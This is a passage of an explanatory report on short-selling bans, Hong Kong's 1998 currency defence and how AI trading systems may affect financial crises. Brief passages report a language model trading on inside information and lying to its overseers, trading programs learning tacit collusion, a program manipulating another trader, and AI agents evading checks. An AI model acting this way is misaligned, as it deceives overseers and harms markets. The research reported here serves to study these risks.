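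Averages could easily hide this danger, because it arises on a few terrible days. Marco Geraci, Tomas Garbaravičius and David Veredas studied extreme moves and found that sharp increases in short selling tended to coincide with sharp falls in financial shares. Officials who want to ban short sales in an emergency can fairly cite this finding, but it doesn't show that either caused the other, since the same bad news could produce both.

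If bans protect banks from runs, banks with a ban should have become safer than similar banks without one. Beber and Pagano tested this in later work with Daniela Fabbri and Saverio Simonelli, using the crises of 2008 and 2011 and matching banks by size and risk. They found the opposite. The estimated probability of default rose more at the banks that had a ban, and the increase was largest at the most fragile ones. Regulators protect the banks they worry about most, so the banks with a ban may have been riskier to begin with, despite the matching. Investors may also have taken the ban as a sign that the regulator had bad news about the banks, much as they did with interest rate increases.

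### Europe and Korea try again

European regulators returned to bans in August 2011, when Belgium, France, Italy and Spain stopped short sales of bank and other financial shares. The bans lasted until February 2012. French bank shares kept falling into September, when the main worry was the banks' potential losses on government bonds, which a ban could not prevent.

In March 2020 Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned short sales of shares in general for about two months. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain did not. The French and German markets both reached their lowest close on 18 March, the day after the French regulator announced its ban, so the French recovery isn't evidence that the ban worked. Late that evening the ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases. Gianfranco Siciliano and Marco Ventoruzzo compared countries with and without bans and found that the bans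 made shares harder to trade and did not support their prices.

South Korea went further and kept a ban for almost 17 months. On Sunday 5 November 2023, its regulator announced that short sales would stop the next day. It said it had found global investment banks illegally selling shares short without borrowing them first, which is called "naked" short selling. Small investors, who blamed short sellers for their losses, had been asking for a ban for years. The KOSPI index rose 5.7% on the first day, to 2,502, and fell 2.3% on the second. It closed at 2,481 on 31 March 2025, the first day short selling was legal again. American shares rose by more than a quarter over the same period.

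That comparison doesn't show that the ban held Korean shares back, since the country's president also declared martial law and was impeached during that time. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban supported prices for 17 months. The authorities used the time to build an electronic system for detecting naked short sales, which dealt with the offence they had complained of, but they could have built it without a ban.

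The ban also left foreign investors wondering whether there would be another. In November 2026, as Korean shares fell, foreign brokers asked local firms whether a new ban was coming. One local official said they feared the authorities could "pull the short selling ban card overnight", according to EconoTimes' *Korea Herald Reports Foreign Brokerages Asked About Possible South Korean Short-Selling Ban* (2026). Foreign investors had sold a net 7.6 trillion won of shares in Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two big chipmakers, between 2 and 6 November.

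Nobody knows how much of this selling came from fear of a ban, but the possibility of a ban can cause even investors who aren't betting against anything to sell. A fund that owns Samsung shares may sell other Korean shares short to limit its risk. If it expects a ban to remove that protection overnight, it has a reason to own fewer Samsung shares now.

Korea's actual measure that week was more precise. It suspended for three months a rule that investors who had borrowed to buy shares must keep collateral worth 140% of their loans. Such a rule forces people to sell when prices fall. The suspension gave those investors no new reason to sell early, although it left their brokers with more risk.

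### Taiwan's three rounds of curbs

Taiwan's regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, restricted short sales three times in November 2026, during the worldwide fall in AI-related shares. It announced each restriction while the market was closed, so nobody could trade before the new rules started.

The first round followed a 4.5% fall on Friday 6 November. The commission cut the daily limit on offers to sell borrowed shares from 30% of a stock's average daily trading to 3%. It also raised the minimum deposit for short sales from 90% of their value to 130%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Tightens Short-Selling Rules After Sharp Market Decline* (2026). A short seller who makes NT$100,000 on a NT$1 million position earns 11% on a NT$900,000 deposit, but less than 8% on a NT$1.3 million one.

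The second round came on 19 November. If a stock fell by 3.5% or more in a day, investors could not sell it short the next day for less than that day's closing price. For example, if the stock closed at 100, short sellers could offer it at 100 or more but not at 99 (陳, 2026, *金管會再出手 跌3.5%隔日平盤下禁空*). The commission also cut the daily limit on borrowed shares from 3% to 1%.

Two days later it applied the price limit to every stock and raised the deposit to 150%. 愛傳媒's *救台股 金管會再祭禁空令 國安基金重申護盤* (2026) reports that the regulator also stopped accepting new put warrants, which pay out when a share falls, and encouraged financial institutions to recall the shares they had lent. This time it was trying to close some of the ways around its rules.

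| Round | Announced | In force | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November | 9 November | 39,702 (6 November) | 43,675 (13 November) |
| 2 | 19 November | 20 November | 38,427 (19 November) | 36,033 (20 November) |
| 3 | 21 November | 23 November | 36,033 (20 November) | 36,812 (23 November); 40,963 (4 December) |

The index rose by 10% in a week in the first round of curbs and fell by 6.2% in a day in the second, so looking at only one round could give a misleading view of their effect. The one-day fall was part of a weekly loss of 17.5% (劉, 2026, *〈台股盤後〉限空令2.0擋不住賣壓狂瀉2393點創史上第三大跌點 本周跌逾7000點跌幅17.5%*). The index then rose by 2.2% on the first day of the third round, and by 4 December it was almost 14% above its level before that round, based on figures in 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電跌55元！台股開高殺低狂瀉1079點 資安股一枝獨秀*.

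None of these changes shows what effect the curbs had. Taiwan's stabilisation fund, which can spend up to NT$500 billion, had been buying shares since the day of the first announcement. The regulator acted only after steep falls, when markets often move a lot in either direction. Prices also depended heavily on news from abroad. The finance ministry blamed the fall on worries about American AI regulation, the returns on AI spending, financing risks and problems at particular companies. The recovery by early December came during a seven-day rise in the Dow Jones index.

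The trading figures give little sign that short sellers drove the worst day. 黃 (2026), in *台股爆多殺多？*, reported that on 20 November foreign investors sold only a small net amount of shares and reduced their bets against the index in the futures market. The article's headline is a question about whether shareholders were driving one another out. On 23 November the index rose even though foreign investors increased those bets by 5,569 contracts, to a net 103,432 (黃 (2026), in *台股強彈778點、三大法人齊站賣方！外資砍近290億元 台幣午後卻轉升了*). Some of these contracts would have protected shares that they still owned. But the futures market remained open to anyone who wanted to bet on a fall, just as index funds had in America.

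The second round might still let researchers estimate the effect of the price limit. According to 三立新聞網's *1028檔跌逾3.5%！金管會揭限空令關鍵 價量齊控盼助市場冷靜* (2026), 1,028 stocks had fallen by more than 3.5%, enough for the limit to apply. Stocks that fell by 3.6% on 19 November faced the limit the next day and stocks that fell by 3.4% did not, although the two groups were probably otherwise much alike. Comparing them would remove the effect of the fund and of foreign news, at least for that one day. The comparison was no longer possible after the third round, which covered all stocks.

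Taiwanese legislators asked on 30 November whether the curbs had worked. The commission's chairman, Peng Jin-lung, replied that Taiwanese shares mainly follow international markets (三立新聞網's *選前急跌惹議！限空令成效存疑 財委會激辯6大風險警訊* (2026)). If so, restricting short selling in Taipei could not have had much effect. The commission set no end date, which avoids a rush on a known expiry date but leaves investors unsure when they can hedge normally again.

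### How to profit from a peg that holds

Hong Kong's trouble in 1998 came from a rule that was part of its currency defence. Since 1983 the territory had pegged its currency at 7.80 to the US dollar through a currency board, which issues local money only against foreign reserves. When someone sells Hong Kong dollars to the board, that money leaves the banking system. The shortage raises interest rates, and the higher rates eventually attract money back. The system is meant to work without officials having to decide anything.

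The system was also very sensitive to sales of Hong Kong dollars. Banks settle payments with one another through accounts at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which runs the currency board, and in 1998 those accounts together held only about HK$2 billion. If speculators sold HK$3 billion, worth less than US$400 million, the banks would be HK$1 billion short on the day they had to pay and would bid against one another for overnight money. On 23 October 1997 the overnight interest rate briefly reached 280% a year, and the Hang Seng share index fell by more than 10%.

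Traders drew a useful conclusion from this. They did not have to break the peg, which had reserves of more than US$90 billion behind it. They only had to make it defend itself, because its defence reliably pushed share prices down. The "double play" of August 1998 went as follows:

1. In the months beforehand, hedge funds borrowed Hong Kong dollars at ordinary interest rates. They did this early so that they would not have to borrow during the attack, when rates would be high.
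2. They bet on a fall in the share index by selling Hang Seng futures.
3. They sold their Hong Kong dollars in large amounts, amid rumours that the peg was about to go.
4. The currency board took in the Hong Kong dollars, and interest rates rose.
5. Higher rates and fear drove shares down, and the funds could buy back their futures at a profit. If the peg did break, they would make money on the currency as well.

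Joseph Yam, who ran the HKMA, later estimated that the funds had borrowed more than HK$30 billion, at a cost of about HK$4 million a day, and had sold about 80,000 futures contracts. Each contract paid HK$50 for every point that the index fell. A fall of 1,000 points would therefore earn

80,000 × 50 × 1,000 = HK$4 billion

which would pay the interest for 1,000 days. If the fall came within 100 days, the funds would keep HK$3.6 billion. Yam was defending his own actions, and outsiders could not check the size of the positions, but the sums show why the ordinary defence did not frighten anyone. Sweden's 500% interest rate had hurt people who were betting against the krona. In Hong Kong a high interest rate was what the speculators were trying to produce.

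### HK$118 billion of shares

In early August the HKMA tried to interrupt the sequence at the fourth step. It used government reserves to buy the Hong Kong dollars that speculators were selling and put them back into the banking system, which kept interest rates from rising as far as they had in 1997. Shares still fell, and by 13 August the index was at 6,660, about 60% below its peak a year earlier.

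The next day the government began to buy shares. Over ten trading days it spent about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion), roughly a sixth of the foreign reserves, on shares in the 33 companies in the index. It also bought futures. It had announced no target or limit. On 28 August, when the month's futures contracts expired, it bought much of the record HK$79 billion of shares traded. The index finished at 7,830, up 17.6% in two weeks.

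If the sellers of all 80,000 contracts had sold at the bottom, that rise of 1,170 points would have cost them about HK$4.7 billion. But many had sold earlier. The index had been close to 8,000 at the end of July, so a fund that sold futures at that time lost mainly its interest and its expected profit.

The method was expensive because the government had to buy shares from everyone who wanted to sell, including ordinary investors happy to get a good price. With the index around 7,000, the speculators' futures were worth about HK$28 billion, and the government spent four times that on shares. The index fell 7% on the next trading day, when the government stopped buying.

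### Taking the profit out of the trade

A week later, on 5 September, the HKMA announced seven lasting reforms of the currency board, two of which directly changed the trade.

First, the HKMA promised every licensed bank that it would exchange Hong Kong dollars for US dollars at 7.75. Until then, banks had only its general commitment to the peg. Second, it let banks borrow Hong Kong dollars overnight against HKMA bills and notes as often as they liked. They paid a posted rate, which rose once a bank had pledged more than half of its holdings. Previously, a bank that borrowed repeatedly could face a penalty rate, so banks had been afraid to borrow.

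Under these rules, the banks that were HK$1 billion short in the example could borrow that amount from the HKMA by the evening. Interest rates would still rise if people sold Hong Kong dollars for long enough, since the peg depends on rates rising, but sales of a few billion would no longer cause a spike. US dollars already backed the bills and notes, so the HKMA was not creating unbacked money.

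The reform made it cheaper to bet against the currency, but it also reduced the gain from doing so. The funds had never expected to earn much from the currency itself, and without the jump in interest rates, selling it no longer added much to their profits on futures. Under a rule that officials should always raise an attacker's costs, the reform would have been a mistake.

The HKMA also moved its promised rate gradually from 7.75 to the official rate of 7.80. It announced that the rate would change by 0.0001 a day from April 1999, and it reached 7.80 after 500 days. Traders knew the change was coming, but at less than half a percent a year it was too small to be worth trading on. The Swiss National Bank could not do this in 2015 because the gap between its limit and what traders thought the franc was worth was much larger.

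On 7 September the government added 30 measures for the share and futures markets. It brought back the rule against selling short below the latest price, which Hong Kong had dropped in 1996, and enforced the two-day deadline for delivering shares, which made naked short selling harder. Investors had to report large futures positions, and the futures exchange demanded bigger deposits on the largest ones. The stock exchange also suspended short sales of three big companies' shares for a time, but bans were a small part of Hong Kong's response.

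### Was it worth the damage to Hong Kong's reputation?

Many economists were appalled at the share purchases. Hong Kong had for years ranked first for economic freedom. Milton Friedman, who had long praised it as a model, called the purchases insane, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that they were unwise and had reduced the HKMA's credibility. The purchases made the government one of the largest shareholders in companies it regulated, including HSBC. Shares might also have been falling for good reasons, since Hong Kong was in a deep recession and property prices were collapsing. The purchases also risked creating moral hazard.

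The outcome was better than the critics expected. The index ended 1998 above 10,000. In November 1999 the government began selling its shares to the public through a new investment fund, the Tracker Fund. By October 2002 it had returned about HK$140 billion of shares to the market and still had some left. The government has not made a habit of buying shares in a crisis, and the peg is still in place.

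The profit is weak evidence that the purchases were wise, since anyone who bought that much near the bottom would have made money. Hong Kong was also lucky with its timing. Russia defaulted on 17 August, three days after the purchases began. The losses that followed nearly destroyed LTCM and left other hedge funds short of money for attacks, and the rise of the yen in October hurt them again. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn, and Hong Kong could follow because its currency was pegged to the dollar. The index would probably have recovered somewhat without the government's purchases.

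The case for the currency-board reforms depends less on luck, because it rests on how the trade made money. A fund that repeated the trade in 1999 would have sold its Hong Kong dollars and seen interest rates barely move. But the HKMA could make that change only because it had written the rule it was changing. In Taiwan in 2026, the authorities faced a shock that no rule in Taipei was causing, because investors worldwide had changed their minds about AI companies.

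Hong Kong also had a warning in October 1997, when overnight rates reached 280%, but it did not change the rule for almost a year. Reform in the quiet months of early 1998 would have cost very little. It came in September, after HK$118 billion of purchases, and nobody can say how much of that an earlier reform would have saved.

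## Markets in which AI systems trade

The hedge funds that attacked Hong Kong spent months building a trade around a rule that anyone could read. An AI trading system might find such a trade much sooner and carry it out in seconds, at the same moment as other similarly built systems. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, used the run-threshold model to work out how AI traders' better information, shared data and models, and speed could affect the risk of a crisis.

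### Why speed makes a run more likely

In the basic model, the run threshold is *c*/*b*, the cost of staying divided by what it pays if no crisis comes, and everyone who tries to leave gets out. Danielsson and Uthemann assume instead that AI traders always get out in time, while a human who tries to leave succeeds only with probability *p*. If *μ* is the share of AI traders, the threshold becomes

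*θ** = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

The term in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried. With *p* = 0.5 and no AI traders, that share is 0.5. The investor at the cut-off still treats every share of investors trying to get out, from none to all, as equally likely, so the share who succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The chance that the system survives is therefore *θ**/0.5. The investor is indifferent when this chance equals *c*/*b*, so if *c*/*b* is 0.25, the threshold is 0.125.

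| Share of AI traders | Share who get out if everyone tries | Run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| All | 1 | 0.25 |

A bank that can survive losing 20% of its deposits is safe in the first two cases but fails in the third. The slow humans are as ready to run as the AI traders, because trying to get out and failing leaves them no worse off than staying. But their attempts drain less money, which makes it safer for everyone else to stay.

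The size of the effect depends on how slow people are. If *p* is 0.9, replacing every human with an AI trader raises the threshold only from 0.225 to 0.25. The effect depends little on intelligence, since a phone app that lets people move their savings at midnight raises *p* too.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe speed as a reason to act before others do, but in their formula everyone chooses once and at the same time. In a real crisis the first sellers also get better prices, so the formula may understate the effect of speed.

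### Better information, and the same information

More accurate private estimates do not move the threshold, but they make investors act more alike on either side of it. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, everyone who tries to leave gets out, and each investor's estimate of the system's resilience can be wrong by up to 0.1. If the actual resilience is 0.28, 10% of investors leave and the system survives. If it is 0.22, 40% leave and the system fails. When estimates can be wrong by only 0.01, nobody leaves at 0.28 and everybody leaves at 0.22.

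More accurate information prevents some needless withdrawals but also removes an early warning. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect AI to absorb small shocks and amplify large ones. They worry that central banks will see calmer markets and conclude that AI is making the system safer.

Shared information is a different problem. Like a precise public statistic, it can make either outcome possible again. Financial firms buy data from the same few vendors, and most can't afford to develop their own advanced models, so they will probably rent them from a handful of suppliers.

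Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, is not convinced that this will make traders more alike. At the Atlanta Fed's May panel discussion, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), he said that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, so two funds could use the same algorithm and still reach different conclusions. He also saw a risk that algorithms will increasingly learn from market data produced by other algorithms. Varied data probably helps most on ordinary days, because in a crisis traders care most about prices and withdrawals, and they all watch the same ones.

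### Can an AI trader predict a central bank?

According to Danielsson and Uthemann, a private AI system deciding whether to sell will take the expected official response into account. If it concludes that the central bank is unprepared, it may sell when it would otherwise have held. Better preparation could therefore prevent a run even if the central bank never has to act.

But they also argue that AI systems will be bad at predicting officials. Neural networks learn from past data, and every crisis is different. Senior officials come and go, are deliberately vague about their intentions, and often don't know themselves what they will do. People come to trust AI on routine decisions, where it has plenty of data, and it may then fail on the rare decisions that matter most.

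These two arguments are compatible, because a trading system needs an estimate of what officials will do, even a poor one. The danger is that many systems will make the same mistake. For example, systems trained on data from the years since 2008, which included many rescues, might all predict another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that markets in general can cope with naive traders whose errors are independent, but perhaps not with AI traders that make the same errors.

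An early simulation suggests what a shared error might look like. Paul Kedrosky, a research fellow at MIT, told the Atlanta Fed panel that it gave language models seven thinly disguised financial crises, from the Great Depression onwards. The models generally predicted that the crises would end well, and they overreacted to trivial events. Traders like these might keep a market steady at the start of a crisis, but they would hold risky positions for too long. Kedrosky called the work purely experimental.

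### Automatic help and the risk of abuse

Central banks usually prefer to decide during a crisis whether to lend and to whom. Danielsson and Uthemann think this will be too slow if AI traders can turn a crisis of days or weeks into one of minutes or hours. They propose facilities that lend automatically once market indicators reach set levels, and say these might have to be open to important firms that are not banks. If AI traders know that the central bank will step in after a fall of a certain size, they have no reason to join a strategy that pays only if prices fall further.

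An automatic promise of rescue is close to the opposite of constructive ambiguity, which leaves banks unsure whether they will be rescued and so gives them a reason to keep more cash. A bank with an automatic promise can work out how little cash it needs.

Suppose a fund thinks an asset could lose 40% of its value in a crisis. To be sure of surviving, it needs $40 of its own money for every $100 of the asset it holds. If the central bank promises to stop any fall at 10%, the fund needs only $10, so the same money supports a position four times as large. Danielsson and Uthemann describe financial firms as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt. An AI system with that goal would take the larger position without anyone telling it to exploit the central bank.

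They suggest limiting moral hazard by fixing the collateral requirements and "haircuts" in advance. A haircut is the amount by which a loan falls short of the value of the collateral. With a haircut of 20%, a bond trading at 100 supports a loan of 80, and if the price falls to 80, it supports a loan of only 64. Such a loan gives the bond's owner cash but does not stop the price from falling. The terms that best limit abuse are therefore unlikely to be the most effective at stopping a run.

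Officials could automate only part of the response, for example by making a short, expensive loan available at once and deciding for themselves whether to do anything larger. This would give people a few hours to think and, unlike a trading halt, would not trap anyone who waited. The Fed's lending in 2023 suggests that a high price need not deter borrowers who need the money.

Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that a central bank's own AI system could choose the intervention, with or without a human supervising it. Traders would then have no published trigger to exploit. But in an unprecedented crisis, the central bank would be relying on AI when Danielsson and Uthemann expect it to be least reliable.

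That system would depend on their second proposal, direct links between official and private AI systems. The central bank's system would query private ones about how they would respond to a measure, combine the answers, and repeat the process until it had an estimate of the overall effect. The Bank of England has already run an exercise of this kind with financial firms, but direct links would be faster and cheaper and allow many more rounds.

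However, asking about a measure reveals that officials are considering it. A central bank could hide its intentions by asking about many measures in calm times, but it would still need truthful answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, told to maximise profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its human overseers. A private system could likewise give whatever answer would get its owner the most generous rescue.

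The third proposal is for regulators to monitor how firms use AI and keep a registry of the systems that perform critical functions, including who supplied each one and what data it was trained on. Danielsson and Uthemann say that some banks already use AI extensively to manage their cash, and that a crisis would be faster and worse if many banks did this with similar systems. A registry wouldn't stop a run, but it would help officials see where one might spread, and it involves no promise that traders could exploit.

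### Two programs that learned not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether trading programs can learn to coordinate without communicating. Its simulated market has two programs given an asset's true value, traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets the price.

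The programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and updates it according to the results. Each program's inputs were the current value of the asset and the previous period's value and price. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Across all their experiments, this took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

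They measured coordination as

*Δ* = (*π*ᶜ − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

where *π*ᶜ is the profit the programs earned, *π*ᴺ is what they would have earned by competing, and *π*ᴹ is what a perfect cartel would have earned. When there was little random trading, *Δ* was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% higher than under competition. On those figures, a perfect cartel would have earned about 13% more than competitors.

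The programs had learned to trade cautiously to keep the price from moving too close to the asset's true value. If the price moved much further than usual, both traded aggressively in the next period, at a cost to themselves, then returned to trading cautiously. This punished any departure from cautious trading, although nobody had programmed them to punish. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, *Δ* fell to zero.

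When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned extra profits, but for a different reason. If an aggressive strategy lost heavily through bad luck, the program gave it a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed low even though the strategy was good. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was none. The complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't change the finding that the programs earned more by letting prices carry less information. For a central bank, this means that AI traders could learn to act together just by watching prices, leaving no messages for a regulator to find.

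AI trading systems are unlikely to learn to attack a peg by trial and error in live trading, because that would take millions of rounds and there have been far too few currency crises. They could learn in a simulation, but its designers would have to guess how the central bank behaves.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes a trading program that learned to manipulate another trader. The program controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social media feed, and the other trader followed the mood of the posts. The manipulation raised the program's profit by about 50%.

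### Less herding than humans

The best evidence that AI traders could steady markets comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025, Federal Reserve). Hansen and Lee had four language models repeat an experiment in which 32 financial professionals had traded an asset after receiving a private signal about its value and seeing how others had traded.

The models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored their own information because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they ignored it, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that greater reliance on AI advice could mean fewer bubbles.

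The models lost money by relying on their own signals even when other people's trades were informative. With extra instructions on how to maximise profit, they followed the crowd more often when it made sense, though still less often than they should have. A financial firm would probably give its trading system similar instructions, so the result without them may overstate how independent such a system would be.

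The models also sometimes made oddly human mistakes. They did well when green meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably wasn't, but very few of their decisions were rational when the researchers swapped the colours. The models tested were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, all much weaker than the systems a firm could use now.

The experiment also defined herding narrowly, as traders ignoring their own information to follow others. If a thousand AI traders receive the same bad forecast and each acts on it, none of them is herding in this sense, but they all sell together. The result therefore doesn't contradict Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about shared data.

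### More running than the bank can survive

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) places language models in a situation where being independent helps less. In one game, 15 depositors chose over 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank could repay everyone with interest if they stayed, but early withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a loss. In another game, eight creditors of a company decided whether to renew their loans as they came due. Seven models played each game five times, with the same model playing every part.

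The bank failed in 77% of games and the company defaulted in 83%. Fu and colleagues then tried three arrangements under which participants could promise not to leave. The simulation enforced these promises, though two of the arrangements let participants withdraw after giving notice. The failure rates in the table come from the counts Fu and colleagues published.

| Arrangement | Bank failed | Company defaulted |
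|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% |
| The bank or company paid for promises | 46% | 49% |
| The bank or company asked for unpaid promises | 29% | 37% |
| Depositors or creditors formed their own coalition | 26% | 43% |

Payment worked least well, partly because it added to the debts of the bank or company, which therefore made few offers. Early commitment by many participants mattered more. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of games ended well, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less.

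Some of this improvement is automatic, because money that depositors have promised to leave in the bank can't be withdrawn in a run. But the promises also affected depositors who hadn't made any. Their stated probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% when there was a coalition, while the figure for all depositors rose towards 53% when there were no promises. Those who refused to join were presumably more nervous, which makes the difference more convincing. One model's stated reasons for staying were the amount others had promised and the fact that nobody had withdrawn.

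Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the outcome depended on what depositors did, and they had no human players for comparison, so the 77% is not a forecast for real banks. But the choice of conditions does not fully explain the failures. When the researchers made conditions easier and repeated the bank game with four of the models, the bank survived only 3 times out of 20.

The choice of model made a large difference. DeepSeek's model never brought down the bank in the original game but made the company default every time. The two GPT models brought down the bank in all ten games without promises and in nine out of ten with a coalition. A regulator would therefore want to know both how many firms share a model and which model it is.

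Hansen and Lee's experiment and this one give different impressions of AI traders because they test different situations. In Hansen and Lee's, other people's trades are evidence about what an asset is worth, and a trader can safely ignore them. In this one, each withdrawal weakens the bank, so a depositor who ignores the others may lose money. Currency crises and bank runs are more like this second situation.

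### What nobody has tested

Neither of these experiments included a central bank, nor did the one by Dou and colleagues, so none of them can show whether AI traders anticipate official measures or whether an automatic facility would calm them. The promises in Fu and colleagues' games are the closest substitute, and they support the idea that a visible, enforceable commitment can stop a run among AI systems. But those commitments came from people with their own money at stake, and the games ended too soon to show whether the commitments would lead anyone to take more risk.

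A better test would add a central bank and vary only what it announces. In some games the bank would publish how far prices must fall before it lends, and in others it would only hint at this. A third set of games would measure moral hazard by letting players choose how much to borrow before the crisis starts.

Two other gaps make it hard to apply the results to real crises. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether AI systems herd more in stressed markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed applied the standard measures of herding to AI systems trading in live markets.

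Simulations of whole markets are also inconclusive. Kedrosky's model suggests that AI systems that watch the whole market and adapt to it start moving together and cause repeated crises once they make up only about 6% of it. In Danielsson and Uthemann's formula, if people get out half the time, a 6% share raises the threshold only from 0.125 to about 0.133. The difference may arise because Kedrosky's traders respond to one another repeatedly, but he gave few details. The simulations in *Machine Spirits* (2026) produced such varied behaviour that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

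### How much AI is there in trading?

In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of its uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is now two years old, and it covered uses from fraud detection to customer service, not just trading. In May 2026 Kedrosky still described AI's presence among trading algorithms as relatively small.

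Small, lightly regulated markets may show how AI will affect trading in larger ones. In prediction markets, people can bet on whether a politician will say a certain word at a press conference. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that betting "no" on every word had been profitable. Kedrosky said that about two hours later, many programs written with AI were placing the same bets and the profit had disappeared. Traders could respond just as quickly to a published weakness in a central bank's rules.

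The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In March, its Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). It asked for more work on AI agents, which act with little supervision, in payments and financial markets. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents might need new rules because they could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

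In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, named collusion and a loss of liquidity as further dangers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity.

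International bodies have reached similar conclusions. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across major economies, warned that widespread use of AI could make markets move together more. In October 2025 it added that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the risks. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF saw benefits for regulators that use AI well, but also advised authorities and exchanges to review their circuit breakers and margin rules in case AI trading makes sudden crashes more likely. These reports are not evidence that AI traders have already caused a crisis.

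British lawmakers have accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter published in April, saying that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The tests will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs during stress, which is one of the gaps in the research. The Bank could also vary the central bank's promises in these simulations to find out whether AI traders sell less when they know that help is coming.

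## AI emergencies outside trading: which lessons carry over

An AI emergency may involve no traders. A fault could disable software that hospitals depend on, companies could rush to buy chips before a ban, or AI agents could evade the checks on their work. Before officials apply a lesson from currency crises, they need to ask who, if anyone, will react to their response.

### Who reacts to the response?

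That question sorts AI shocks into four groups. The sorting is an inference from the financial cases, not an established classification.

| Who reacts | Example | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A faulty update makes a widely used model give wrong answers | Backups, published procedures and drills |
| People and firms pursuing their own gain | Buyers stockpile chips before a ban; lenders count on a rescue | Removing the reward for moving early; limiting rescues in advance |
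| AI systems that adapt to checks | Agents copy a form of cheating that passes review | Testing each check on the systems themselves; separating agents |
| Attackers who want the harm | Criminals use a stolen model against a power grid | Secrecy, deterrence and protection for the weakest points |

The financial lessons apply best to firms, buyers and lenders because, like currency traders, they want a profit and act early, based on a guess about how officials will respond. But an attacker may accept a loss to cause damage, so making the attack slightly more expensive may achieve nothing.

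A single event can also move from one group to another. Suppose a fault appears in a model that many banks use. At first this is only a malfunction to be fixed. If officials then hint that they may suspend the model, its customers rush to book capacity with a rival, which can't serve them all. Lenders see the customers leaving and refuse to renew the developer's loans, while criminals send the banks fake repair instructions. If officials are still following the plan for a malfunction at this point, they are making a run worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives some reason to expect such mixed events. It links recent failures to control AI agents with a growing operational threat to the financial system, and warns that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

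### Buying chips before the ban

The clearest evidence that firms act before a rule takes effect comes from AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have learned to expect further restrictions.

Buying early is close to a one-way bet. Suppose a company will need $100 million of chips next year. Buying them now costs an extra $10 million in interest and lost value, while a ban would force the company to spend an extra $50 million on substitutes. If *p* is the probability of a ban, buying early pays when

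*p* × $50 million > $10 million

so the company should buy if it thinks the chance is above 20%. If no ban comes, it can still use the chips.

In 2024 the rush was for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of it since early that year. One source said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from these chips in the first half of the year, but the amount stockpiled was unknown. The US imposed the expected restrictions in December.

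Better figures exist for the H20, a processor Nvidia weakened to comply with the American rules. According to Nikkei Asia, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on it. They asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts all Chinese orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more.

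On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers (Nvidia, 2025).

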